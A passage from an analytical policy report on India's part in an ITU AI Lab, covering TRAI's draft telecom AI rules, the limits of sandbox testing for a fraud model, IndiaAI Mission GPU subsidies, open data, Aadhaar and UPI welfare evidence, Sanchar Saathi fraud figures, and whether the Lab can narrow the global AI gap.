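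The proposal to hold operators accountable for the AI systems they buy may be the most useful of these. An operator that can't blame its supplier has a good reason to test the supplier's product on its own subscribers, and a technical sandbox is a sensible place to do that. The draft would therefore create some demand for the kind of facility the Lab offers, at least in telecoms.

*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) suggests that software managing network traffic could count as high-risk, because a mistake could disrupt service across an area, while a chatbot for routine questions might rank lower. The fraud model is harder to place because it cannot bring down a network but can cut off a person who needs a phone for work, payments and emergency calls. Operators would weigh the effects on consumers as well as on the network, so the model probably belongs in the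 high-risk group if it suspends lines automatically. If a person reviewed each case before suspension, it could arguably be rated medium-risk.

Kumar adds that companies would have to check whether a system works correctly, gives fair results and is reliable. That is close to the list from the New Delhi workshop, and it leaves the same question open, since EconoTimes mentions no particular test or pass mark. TEC's standards would be an obvious choice. If TRAI referred to them in the final text, a voluntary procedure would become close to a normal duty for India's phone companies. Otherwise each operator could define fairness for itself, and the officer who approves the system would work for the company that wants to use it.

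The proposals on incidents are also unfinished. Operators would record and investigate every AI incident and report the worst to TRAI. The draft has four levels of severity, from low to critical, but TRAI has not defined them or set deadlines for reports, as Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* points out. The definitions will determine which incidents operators must report. If "critical" means a network failure, operators may never tell TRAI about 500 honest people who lose their phones in region B.

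The press accounts also differ on who would keep the records. EconoTimes describes one central database for incidents and another for user harm, while Free Press Journal reports that operators would maintain their own centralised databases. A single national database would be much better for spotting patterns, because each operator sees only its own incidents.

### What a sandbox test can miss

The fraud model's test had one fraudster for every ten honest subscribers. Developers often use such a mix because they need enough examples of fraud to measure anything. On a real network fraud is likely to be much rarer. If one subscriber in a thousand is a fraudster, a region with a million subscribers has 1,000 fraudsters and 999,000 honest people. With exactly the same error rates as in the sandbox, the results would be:

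| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent subscribers caught | 900 | 900 |
| Honest subscribers wrongly flagged | 19,980 | 49,950 |
| Share of flagged subscribers who are honest | 95.7% | 98.2% |

Most of the people the model flagged in the sandbox had committed fraud, but nearly all of those it flags in deployment are innocent, even though the model has not changed. A review team that expected 1,400 cases from region B would receive more than 50,000. It would probably start approving suspensions without reading them, which would in practice remove the human check that made the system look safe. A team can do this calculation before deployment, but it needs a good estimate of how common fraud is, which the sandbox data does not contain.

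Scale has other effects that cannot be seen in a test with one company. If all operators buy the same model and share their lists of suspects, a seasonal worker whose SIM card is wrongly cancelled may be unable to get another from any operator, even though this counts as a single error in the sandbox.

Conditions also change after the test. Criminals find out what triggers a flag and stop doing it, which makes fraud detection harder than predicting the load on a mast. A new payment app or a flood can also change how honest people use their phones.

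Misuse is even harder to test for, because a system may work perfectly while it is being misused. Software that picks out unusual calling patterns could help an official find a journalist's sources. Its fairness and robustness results would be the same whether or not it was used this way, and no simulation can predict what a future government will want. Limits on who may use the system, enforced by courts, offer more protection against misuse than any test.

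Supporters of sandboxes tend to answer that finding some of the problems early is very valuable. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *Experts Urge Real-World Testing for AI-Powered Digital Public Infrastructure*, Narun Popattanachai, of Thailand's Office of the Council of State, said his country had run more than 30 sandbox projects and that 30 to 40% had failed. He considered this a good sign because the faults were found before national deployment. At least nine projects failed, and if even a few of them would have gone on to harm the public, the sandbox was probably worth the money. The failure rate shows that the tests are more than a formality. But projects also fail because the money runs out or a partner leaves, and the more important number is how many of the projects that passed went wrong later.

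Supporters can also point out that tests can be repeated. Y.3181 lets the orchestrator follow changes in the live network and send them back to the designer, who updates the simulation. Teams can mix real and simulated data, and create rare failures that nobody has recorded. These methods handle gradual technical change well, but they work less well against criminals, who deliberately and secretly adapt to the model.

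Datasphere Initiative (2026) now defines an AI sandbox more modestly, as a "controlled learning environment" with set conditions, time limits and safeguards, in which several groups learn from the evidence. A sandbox of this kind doesn't certify that a system is safe everywhere. Its value depends largely on who takes part and who sees the results. In its 2025 survey, the think tank found that civil society and universities are often missing from AI sandboxes and warned that weak public reporting can undermine trust. A charity that works with seasonal workers, for example, could have warned the fraud team about the workers' calling habits before anyone built the model.

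A sandbox is probably best used before a small live trial. If the phone company tried its model on 10,000 ordinary subscribers in region B, with no automatic suspensions, it could expect to catch about nine fraudsters and wrongly flag about 500 honest people. Reviewers would notice the problem within days, and nobody would have lost phone service.

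## India's shared computing, open data and digital public infrastructure

India says it brings shared computing, open datasets and digital public infrastructure (DPI) to the Lab. Its pool of computing is large for a public programme, but most of it was idle in early 2026. Its data platform has grown quickly, although people download little from it. The identity and payment systems in its DPI reach most Indians. Researchers have found that such systems can improve welfare payments but can also cut people off from them.

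### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies computing

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. Private companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta install graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models, and rent them to approved users. The government does not buy most of these chips itself. Officials count a GPU as "onboarded" when a supplier has committed it to the scheme.

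Suppliers bid for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the rate. Companies that join later must match or undercut that rate, according to *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to parliament from the electronics ministry (MeitY). The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. The table lists the lowest hourly bids for a single chip, taken from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and its last column shows the rate after the full subsidy.

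| Chip | Lowest bid per hour | User pays after 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | ₹27 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹58 | ₹35 |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹68 | ₹41 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | ₹82 |
| Nvidia H200 | ₹140 | ₹84 |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 |

The cheap chips at the top suit small models and everyday use, while a team training a large model would choose the H100, H200 or B200. The H200 is newer and better than the H100 but costs less here, and two H200s cost almost five times as much as one. These prices evidently depend on how companies chose to bid as well as on their hardware costs.

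Start-ups with AI experience, small businesses, public bodies and researchers may apply. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) notes that researchers need an h-index of at least five, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent record. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval each month, and a committee reviews larger ones. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 5,000 is enough to run eight chips for 26 days.

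Government bodies are the largest group of users. They ran 78 of the 190 projects that the Mission had approved by March 2026, while start-ups and small businesses ran 76 and universities and researchers ran 27, according to a parliamentary reply reported by IANS (2026).

### What "one third of the global average cost" means

Scindia told the October workshop that India had onboarded more than 38,000 high-end GPUs at about one third of the global average cost. The count is correct (the March reply gave 38,231), but "high-end" overstates the quality of the pool, which includes the L4.

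The price claim needs more explanation. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) gives the price as ₹65 an hour, "nearly one third of the global average cost", without defining that average. An earlier reply to parliament suggests where it came from. In MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), the ministry put the average bid at ₹115.85 an hour, 42% below market prices. A user who gets the full subsidy pays 60% of the bid, so the user's share of the market price is:

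*0.58 × 0.60 = 0.35*

If this is how officials worked it out, the "global average" is the market price of a similar mix of chips in early 2025, or about ₹200 an hour. The claim then fairly describes what users pay, but not what the computing costs India, because taxpayers cover the other 40% of the bid. It is also not evidence that Indian data centres cost less to run than others.

The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports that ₹65 an hour is an average across all the chips and that an H100 costs ₹92. The H100 price matters most to model-builders. In Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, put the global market rate at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or up to ₹259 at the exchange rate of the time, so an H100 costs an Indian user roughly 36 to 43% of that rate. This is still a large discount, but all these comparisons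 use market prices from 2025, and a buyer in late 2026 would need to check them again.

### Why so many chips are idle

In February 2026, Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users on the computing portal and 15,114 GPUs in use. A month later, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users were running a fifth of the chips. The two figures may measure different things, since a chip assigned to a team can sit idle while the team prepares its data. veda.ng, a personal website, relays numbers that the *Economic Times* took from a letter to the suppliers: 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 used.

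Demand for GPUs was still weak in October, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies struggling to get chips, memory and power.

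Both reports can be true, because companies cannot always use the subsidised chips. telecomlive blames slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money, since start-ups must still pay 60% of the bill. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), said that leases end after seven days, which is risky for a team whose training run lasts ten. He also estimated that more than 60% of the start-ups that apply want the chips for inference, or running a finished model for customers. A chatbot company, for example, needs chips every day for years at a predictable price, which a short lease does not provide.

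Reliability is another complaint. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, mentioned past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older public AI supercomputer, and argued that computing systems are harder to run reliably than to build. He also said many of the available chips suit inference better than training the largest models. If so, the seven-day lease is a poor match for the hardware as well as the customers.

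The government's remedy is to guarantee suppliers an income. In the current round for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to users as they apply. It also plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to anyone in the world, at commercial rates higher than the subsidised ones.

Buying time in advance moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the taxpayer. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost between ₹25 billion and ₹74 billion at the two hourly rates an official used as examples, ₹57 and ₹168. The Mission's five-year computing budget is ₹45.6 billion. The government may pay less or buy only part of the time, but it would be wise to fix the leases before committing the money.

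The 20,000 extra GPUs in Scindia's speech are also behind schedule. In February, NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reported Vaishnaw's promise to add them "in the coming weeks". Eight months later, Scindia still described them as being added, and the current round covers half that number.

### How far 38,000 GPUs go

If every chip ran all year without a break, the pool would supply:

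*38,000 × 8,760 hours = about 333 million GPU-hours*

Divided among India's roughly 1.45 billion people, the pool provides 0.23 GPU-hours each, or 14 minutes, a year. With 7,418 chips at work, that falls to less than three minutes. Nobody would divide computing this way, and a good model produced with a few hundred chips can serve millions of people. But with so little computing per person, the pool could not run a heavily used AI service for the whole country.

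The pool is also small compared with the leading companies' machines. By mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis, more than five times India's total, and companies have built larger sites since. Colossus was designed so that its chips could work together on one model, but India's chips belong to 14 or 15 suppliers in separate data centres, so no single project could use them all at once.

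For India's purposes, it is more useful to compare the shared computing pool with what researchers and start-ups had before, which was usually very little. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives government figures from August of 237 approved projects with a combined 9.3 million GPU-hours. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, a substantial amount for a university group. The total is still less than 3% of what the pool could supply in a year.

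### Open data and AI Kosh

AI Kosh, the Mission's platform for datasets and models, held 367 datasets in May 2025. By February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models across 20 sectors, including farming and health. Its use has grown less. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) lists 385,000 visits, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025. The platform had over 5,500 datasets by then, so each had been downloaded fewer than five times on average.

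A low average is normal for a catalogue, because most people want the same few items. Still, the number of datasets is a poor measure of progress. A department can add hundreds of small tables in an afternoon, while a thousand hours of carefully transcribed speech in a neglected language, which would be worth far more, would count as one dataset.

The terms of use depend on who supplied the data. The 2017 Government Open Data License covers much Indian government data and lets anyone reuse non-sensitive public data, including for profit, if they credit the source. AI Kosh also takes data from companies and other non-government bodies, which may set narrower terms. Developers therefore have to check each dataset's licence, especially before building a commercial product or using the data abroad.

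Language coverage is hard to judge because the government's totals sort the catalogue by sector. Bhashini, a separate public service for translation and speech, gives some idea. It supported 20 Indian languages according to the December document and more than 36 according to the February one. The later figure may include languages for which Bhashini offers translation but not speech. Neither figure measures quality, and a service that is excellent in Hindi can be nearly useless in Santali.

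Several critics think the Mission has its priorities wrong. A parliamentary committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* sets out the budget, and these are the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's (2026) figures for some of its parts:

| Part of the Mission | Five-year budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | ₹45.6 billion | 44% |
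| Indian AI models | ₹19.7 billion | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | ₹19.4 billion | 19% |
| Skills | ₹8.8 billion | 9% |
| Datasets | ₹2.0 billion | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | ₹0.2 billion | 0.2% |

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper without public help because huge companies compete to supply it, and that chips are nearly worthless within about eight years. Sahdev sees India's languages as its real advantage. Subbarao made a similar point to Singh, saying that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on.

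The recent chip shortage weakens the first half of this argument, because a start-up that cannot get a chip this year is not helped by prices that fall over a decade. Data is also of limited use without computing. But with so many of the subsidised chips idle, the Mission would probably do more good by spending any additional money on data. Moving 5% of the computing budget to datasets would more than double their funding, and foreign companies are unlikely to pay for recordings of farmers speaking Santali.

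The budget for safe and trusted AI is even smaller, at a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads. This part of the Mission is the closest to the purpose of the Lab's Sandbox. DoT is already involved in it through TEC, which is a partner in three of the first eight projects. One of them is building tools to assess the fairness of AI models.

### Indian models with public support

The Mission has chosen 20 proposals for Indian AI models. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which can handle speech or images as well as text, and eight are for small language models. By August 2026, Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, had produced two language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gnani.AI had launched a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI had launched a video generator. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, had launched multilingual models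 covering 22 Indian languages.

Launching the models within about a year of selection was an achievement, but it does not show how good they are. The most useful test would compare them with the best free foreign models on work that Indians need, such as answering a question about crop insurance in spoken Odia. A model could be worse at mathematics than a Chinese or American one and still be the better choice for that job. If it were worse at that job too, the main reason to pay for it would be independence from foreign suppliers.

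Companies that build models with public money keep the intellectual property, and the Takshashila Institution points out that users of the subsidised chips have no duty to share the models or datasets they produce. The government selected Sarvam to build an open-source model. It matters a good deal for the Lab whether the other teams publish theirs, because the Lab is supposed to leave countries with things that others can reuse.

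Under the subsidy, the government would pay ₹987 million, or 40%, of Sarvam's ₹2.47 billion bill for 4,096 H100s over six months, according to press figures relayed by veda.ng. This allocation comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for the 237 projects, so the government's total probably leaves out the model-builders. In return, the state would take a 1 to 2% stake in Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would give taxpayers a share of any profit, but it would also give the government a reason to favour Sarvam over its rivals.

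In November 2026 Sarvam drew criticism for offering customers open-weight models from China alongside others. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government denied any misuse of its support, which it said was for developing Indian models and separate from the company's commercial services. Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on GPUs it bought with private investment.

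If those accounts are correct, Sarvam has done nothing improper. Hosting other people's models is ordinary business, and Indian customers benefit from the choice. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that the questions about public support are legitimate but think the larger fault is in government policy, which they argue backs a few chosen companies without building the wider industry those companies need. The scheme's record partly supports them, since the seven-day lease is least suited to start-ups that want to run models for customers.

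### Identity, payments and data exchange

India's digital public infrastructure is older than the Mission, and people usually describe it in layers. The identity layer is Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The payment layer includes the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between accounts at different banks and handles more than 20 billion payments a month. The data layer lets people pass official records between organisations. DigiLocker, for example, stores digital certificates, and licensed firms called account aggregators send bank records to a lender with the customer's consent.

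None of these layers needs AI, but an AI service can use them all. Suppose a farmer who cannot read phones to ask why a government payment has not arrived:

1. Speech software such as Bhashini's turns the question into text, and a language model works out what the farmer wants.
2. Aadhaar confirms who is calling, for instance with a code sent to the farmer's phone.
3. With the farmer's consent, the service fetches the payment record and finds that the bank account number is wrong.
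4. The farmer corrects it, the payment goes to the right account, and the software explains this aloud.

With digital public infrastructure such as Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payments system, a chatbot can solve a user's problem instead of only describing the rules. For this reason, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, called Aadhaar and UPI "the backbone for scalable AI solutions" in the Press Information Bureau's *India Must Harness AI as a Force for Social Good* (2025). India already has parts of such a service. The Kisan e-Mitra assistant answers farmers' questions about government schemes, and the company Sarvam is working with the Aadhaar authority on AI for the authority's services.

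The same connections make mistakes more serious. If the software gets a spoken number wrong and the service acts on it, the money goes to a stranger. A sensible design would read every change back to the farmer and keep the old details until a person had confirmed the new ones.

### Who gains and who loses access

The best evidence on digital identity in Indian welfare comes from two large experiments by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar. *Building State Capacity* (2016) examines biometric smartcards for job and pension payments in Andhra Pradesh. The state introduced the cards in randomly chosen areas first, so the researchers could compare these with areas that did not have them yet. Payments became faster, more predictable and less prone to theft by officials, and the researchers found no sign that poor people lost access.

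Their later study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), found worse results among about 15 million people in Jharkhand who received subsidised food. The state's requirement that they prove their identity through Aadhaar did not reduce theft on average, and it made collecting food more costly. Nearly a quarter had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, and the value of the food this group received fell by 10%. The state later used the new records to cut supplies to shops that should have had stock left over. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received.

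Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no smartcard, while Jharkhand required people to pass an identity check to get food. The two programmes used similar technology, so a government that copied the fingerprint reader without a fallback for people without working identification could expect a result closer to Jharkhand's.

The government replies that nobody should go without a benefit for lack of Aadhaar. The Aadhaar authority has told agencies to accept other proof when fingerprints fail, as they often do for manual workers and old people. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare by four judges to one but struck down a provision that let private companies demand it. These protections may fail in practice, because the person who must accept other proof in a village shop is often the dealer, who may not know the rule or may gain from ignoring it.

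AI can repeat the problem of removing real people from official lists. In its report, the parliamentary committee praises an AI attendance system in Assam's schools for removing 400,000 "ghost students", children who existed only in the records. The state saved a great deal of money on meals and uniforms if all of them were ghosts, but if even 2% were real children with poor attendance or a bad photograph, 8,000 were wrongly removed. The committee does not mention how anyone checked whether the removed students were real.

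Privacy is the other long-running dispute. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees for a login that displayed the personal details behind any Aadhaar number she entered. The Aadhaar authority replied that its biometric data was safe and that somebody had misused a search tool meant for officials. That may well be true, but fraudsters can use names, addresses and phone numbers without biometric data. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 sets duties for organisations that hold personal data, but lets the central government exempt its own agencies.

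### Sanchar Saathi and the fraud figures

Scindia cited Sanchar Saathi, DoT's website and app against telecom fraud, as his example of AI in public use. People can use it to see which mobile connections are in their name, report any they do not recognise, and block a lost phone. DoT also runs face-matching software on the photographs subscribers provide when they buy a SIM card, to find the same face under several names. Operators then ask those subscribers to prove their identity again and disconnect those who fail.

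Scindia credited the service with cutting off 71.4 million fraudulent connections, tracing over 3.5 million lost handsets and preventing more than ₹50 billion of potential fraud, IANS reported. The disconnected lines equal about 6% of India's roughly 1.2 billion mobile connections, though operators cut them off over several years.

The total counts disconnections, not proven frauds. Some lines belong to criminals, but others belong to people who missed the message asking them to verify their identity or who had moved away. The website also lets people report their own connections that they no longer need, and closing those prevents no crime. The minister gave no breakdown by cause and did not say how many lines operators restored after complaints. If only 1% of the disconnections were mistakes, more than 700,000 connections were wrongly cut off.

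The number has also at least doubled in ten months. Publicly cited totals in December 2025 ranged from under 20 million to more than 30 million. DoT may have stepped up its work, or it may now count more kinds of disconnection.

A "traced" phone has not necessarily been returned to its owner. When somebody puts a new SIM card into a phone reported lost, the network recognises the handset and alerts the police, but the owner gets it back only if the police collect it. In late 2025 the government reported at least two million phones traced and somewhat over 700,000 returned. That is roughly a third at best, though the service is still useful to several hundred thousand people.

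The estimate of fraud prevented is the least reliable of the three. DoT rates phone numbers by their risk of fraud, and banks use the ratings to block or question payments. The stopped payments add up to a large sum, but some were legitimate, and some criminals tried again from another number. Data on victims' losses over time would be more convincing.

### The order to preinstall the app

On 28 November 2025 DoT ordered phone makers to put the Sanchar Saathi app on every new phone sold in India within 90 days, and to add it by software update to phones already on their way to shops. It also told them to make sure that nobody disabled or restricted the app's functions. DoT sent the order to the companies privately, and Reuters made it public on 1 December.

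Opposition politicians and digital rights groups objected that a government app people could not remove might become a surveillance tool. Apple reportedly planned to refuse. DoT argued that criminals copy the serial numbers of genuine handsets, and that buyers of second-hand phones need an easy way to check what they are buying. This is a real problem and a reason to offer the app, but it does not explain why people should be unable to delete it.

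Scindia said on 2 December that users were free to remove the app, which seemed inconsistent with the wording of the order. A day later the government withdrew the requirement, saying the app had become popular enough without it, with 14 million downloads and 600,000 new registrations in a single day. Installing the app has been voluntary since then. The face matching never depended on the app. DoT runs it on the operators' records, so subscribers cannot opt out by not installing the app.

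## Would India's part in the Lab narrow the AI gap?

The argument that India's part in the Lab would narrow the AI gap needs four premises:

1. The pilot countries lack computing power, data, skills and institutions.
2. The Lab can supply enough of them to matter.
3. What works in India can work in the other pilot countries.
4. The Lab's pilots will grow into services that people use.

Neither Scindia nor the ITU makes the argument in exactly this form, but their statements rely on something close to it. The gap narrows only if the countries behind gain faster than those ahead. The Lab could do some good without achieving that in a country where one of these premises is false, for example by training a few dozen engineers in Lusaka who never build a national service. If India got a working farm chatbot from the Lab and Zambia got a workshop, both would be better off, but the gap between them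 would be wider.

### What the pilot countries lack

Most of the ten countries are clearly short of what the Lab offers, such as computing power and people who can test an AI system. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises a report by the UN secretary-general that sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The United Arab Emirates and Mozambique would presumably be near opposite ends.

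A sceptic could still reply that the problem is solving itself because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a very hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

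Suppose a million farmers each ask a chatbot 100 questions a year. At the first price, the answers would cost $30 million, which few agriculture ministries could afford. At the second, they would cost $40,000. Actual costs could differ because farmers' questions are unlike exam questions, and speech software would add to the bill, but the saving would still be large even if these estimates were well off.

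Roodman and Bye warn, however, that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the task. Earlier research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall in the cost of a correct answer at 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on another. The same paper found that the price of running the most advanced models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. A country would therefore save money by using models with last year's abilities instead of the newest ones.

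Epoch AI has found that the best open models that run on a consumer-grade GPU trail the leading models by a year or less. The abilities that leading models had a year ago are probably enough for most public services. A university in Harare can therefore run a good model on a machine that costs about as much as a used car, if the university has steady electricity.

Cheaper models don't help with most of the other shortages. Somebody still has to record farmers speaking Bemba, a major Zambian language, and transcribe the recordings. The cost of that work is mainly wages and travel, which do not fall 13-fold a year. The chatbot also needs local soil records and prices, and the farmer needs a phone. The ministry needs somebody who would notice if the model gave bad advice about a pesticide. In many countries, the salaries of ten agricultural advisers would come to more than the $40,000 cost of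 the chatbot's answers.

The premise is therefore right about data, skills and institutions, but increasingly wrong about computing power for everyday use. Governments should be especially careful about buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That is far less than 13-fold, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as better models and competition between their sellers. A ministry gets that part of the saving by switching models, whether or not it owns hardware.

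The gap in capacity to build a leading model is enormous. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 40 times the number of chips in India's public pool. No version of the Lab could close this gap, and most pilot countries should worry about a different one.

### Whether the Lab can supply enough

The best evidence that modest help can matter comes from another programme, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which gives African start-ups access to computing and is endorsed by the G7 group of rich democracies. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reports that in the Hub's first year 130 start-ups used GPUs on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. One of them, Crane AI Labs, used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. Another company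 linked to the Hub, Chestify AI Labs, has screened nearly 50,000 patients with software that helps to read chest X-rays.

UNDP does not say how much of this the companies would have done without the Hub, and Chestify may well have screened most of its patients with computing it already had. Still, the examples are on a scale for which the ITU could plausibly find computing credits. Small teams with a clear purpose can do useful work with an amount of computing that would be negligible to a large AI company.

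The objection is that the Lab has very little money to narrow the gap. In his report, the UN secretary-general suggested a Global Fund for AI with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. According to Digital Watch, the fund would lift some countries out of the lowest tier in two to four years and help some others reach the tier above. Even $1 billion is more than thirty times the extra contributions the ITU received in 2025 for all its work, including radio and connectivity. The Lab's standard plan also lasts only ten months. If the UN's estimate is roughly right, one round of the Lab can't move a country like Mozambique very far.

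The Lab's cost rules make this worse, because the host country pays for most of the work and the states that can most easily afford a Lab need it least. The United Arab Emirates could easily pay. Zambia, which defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020 and spent years renegotiating it, would have to weigh the same expense against needs such as teachers' salaries. If only the better-off pilots go on to a full Lab, the programme could widen the differences among the ten pilot countries.

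Supporters can fairly reply that somebody else may pay, as Japan did for the ITU's workshops in Asia, and that the ITU mainly contributes organisation. But the premise then depends on donors nobody has yet named.

India could help narrow the gap by lending computing power. One per cent of its public pool is about 380 chips, which would supply 3.3 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously. That is more than a third of what the IndiaAI Mission had approved for all 237 of its projects by August. At the average bid of ₹116 per GPU-hour, this would cost about ₹390 million. Most of the pool was idle in early 2026, so lending one per cent then would have had little effect on Indian users.

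The accounts of the New Delhi workshop don't suggest any such offer. IANS wrote that India brings its model of shared computing, which amounts to advice on how to organise a scheme. That advice is useful, but a country without chips can't do much with a method for sharing them. India's plan to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad would give Zambia access at commercial rates, which it can already get from other sellers.

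### Whether Indian systems work abroad

India has a better record here than most countries, and its strongest example is identity software. In 2018 a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore started MOSIP, a free open-source platform for national identity systems. It draws on the experience of Aadhaar, but each government runs its own copy and keeps its own data. The Philippines used it to register more than 80 million people by the end of 2023. Ethiopia's system, Fayda, had registered more than 20 million people by late 2025, out of a target of 90 million. Morocco, Togo and Sri Lanka have also worked with the software.

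The Philippine case also shows that free software does not remove the need to manage contractors. By using it, the government avoided a licence fee and dependence on a single foreign vendor, and registration went quickly. But tens of millions of people waited months or years for a plastic card, and in 2024 the central bank ended its contract with the company that made them.

Payments are a weaker case than Indian officials tend to suggest. The countries they list as accepting UPI are mostly places where Indian travellers can pay with an Indian app. Nepali shops have taken such payments since 2024, which is good for tourism, but Nepalis pay one another through Nepali systems. The central banks of Namibia and Peru went further in 2024 and agreed to build their own instant payment systems with the international arm of the company that runs UPI. Peru's system will be worth watching because Peru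 is also one of the Lab's pilots, but it will succeed only if Peruvians, who already have popular payment apps, use it.

India has also offered systems that few countries adopted. In July 2021 it held an online meeting to offer CoWIN, its vaccination platform, free to any country. Officials from more than a hundred countries attended, but few governments seem to have used the platform. Many already had health software that their staff knew, and replacing it during a pandemic would have been risky.

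Training is easier for India to share with other countries. India has paid for foreign officials to attend courses since 1964 through its technical cooperation programme, ITEC. In 2023 the Indian Institute of Technology Madras opened a campus in Zanzibar, part of Tanzania, which is also a pilot country. The campus's first degrees were in data science and AI. A graduate who stays in Dar es Salaam will probably do more for Tanzania than a ten-month Sandbox project.

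The main objection is that India's systems depend on India's size. This table compares India with two of the smaller pilots, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024. The last row shows the cost per person of a hypothetical system that costs $5 million to build regardless of how many people use it.

| | India | Nepal | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.45 billion | 30 million | 21 million |
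| Size of economy | $3.9 trillion | $43 billion | $26 billion |
| GDP per person | $2,700 | $1,450 | $1,200 |
| Cost per person of a $5 million system | 0.3 cents | 17 cents | 24 cents |

Income per person differs only about twofold, but the system costs each Zambian about 70 times as much as each Indian. Speech recognition, legal advice on data protection and a team to test models also have costs that depend little on population. Businesses will pay to build good speech software for Hindi because hundreds of millions of people speak it. Without public money, nobody is likely to build it for Lozi, which has perhaps a million speakers.

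The Indian state can also keep paying for a system until it becomes useful. It began enrolling people in Aadhaar in 2010 and launched UPI in 2016, and it has since paid banks billions of rupees a year to process small payments without charging merchants. Digital programmes in Zambia and Nepal have to survive interruptions that India's did not face. Zambia gets most of its electricity from dams, and during the 2024 drought many homes had power for only a few hours a day. Nepal's government fell in September 2025 after protests that began over a ban on social media.

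Supporters can fairly reply to the point about cost that Zambia need not spend the $5 million if India has already spent it and publishes the result. Avoiding repeated spending is the main appeal of open source, and MOSIP shows that it can work. They could add that size and capability vary widely within India. Bihar, a state on the Nepalese border, is poorer per person than Nepal. A service that works in a village there already works with weak electricity, low literacy and cheap phones.

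Language strengthens this answer for Nepal and weakens it for Zambia. Nepali and Maithili, Nepal's two most widely spoken languages, are among the 22 listed in India's constitution, so Indian teams with public support are already building models for them. If those teams publish their models, Nepal gets a valuable resource at almost no cost. Indian data contains nothing comparable for Zambian languages such as Bemba and Lozi. Zambia could still use Indian software tools and methods of collecting speech, but it would have to collect the speech itself.

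Projects that work in India will probably work fairly often in Nepal, and in Zambia mainly when the product is software or training that does not depend on local data. Tanzania may learn more from Kenyan work on Swahili than from work done in Bengaluru, and Mozambique may learn more from Brazilian work on Portuguese. The Lab would do better to let each country learn from whichever other country has the most similar problem than to treat India as the general model.

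### Why pilots seldom grow

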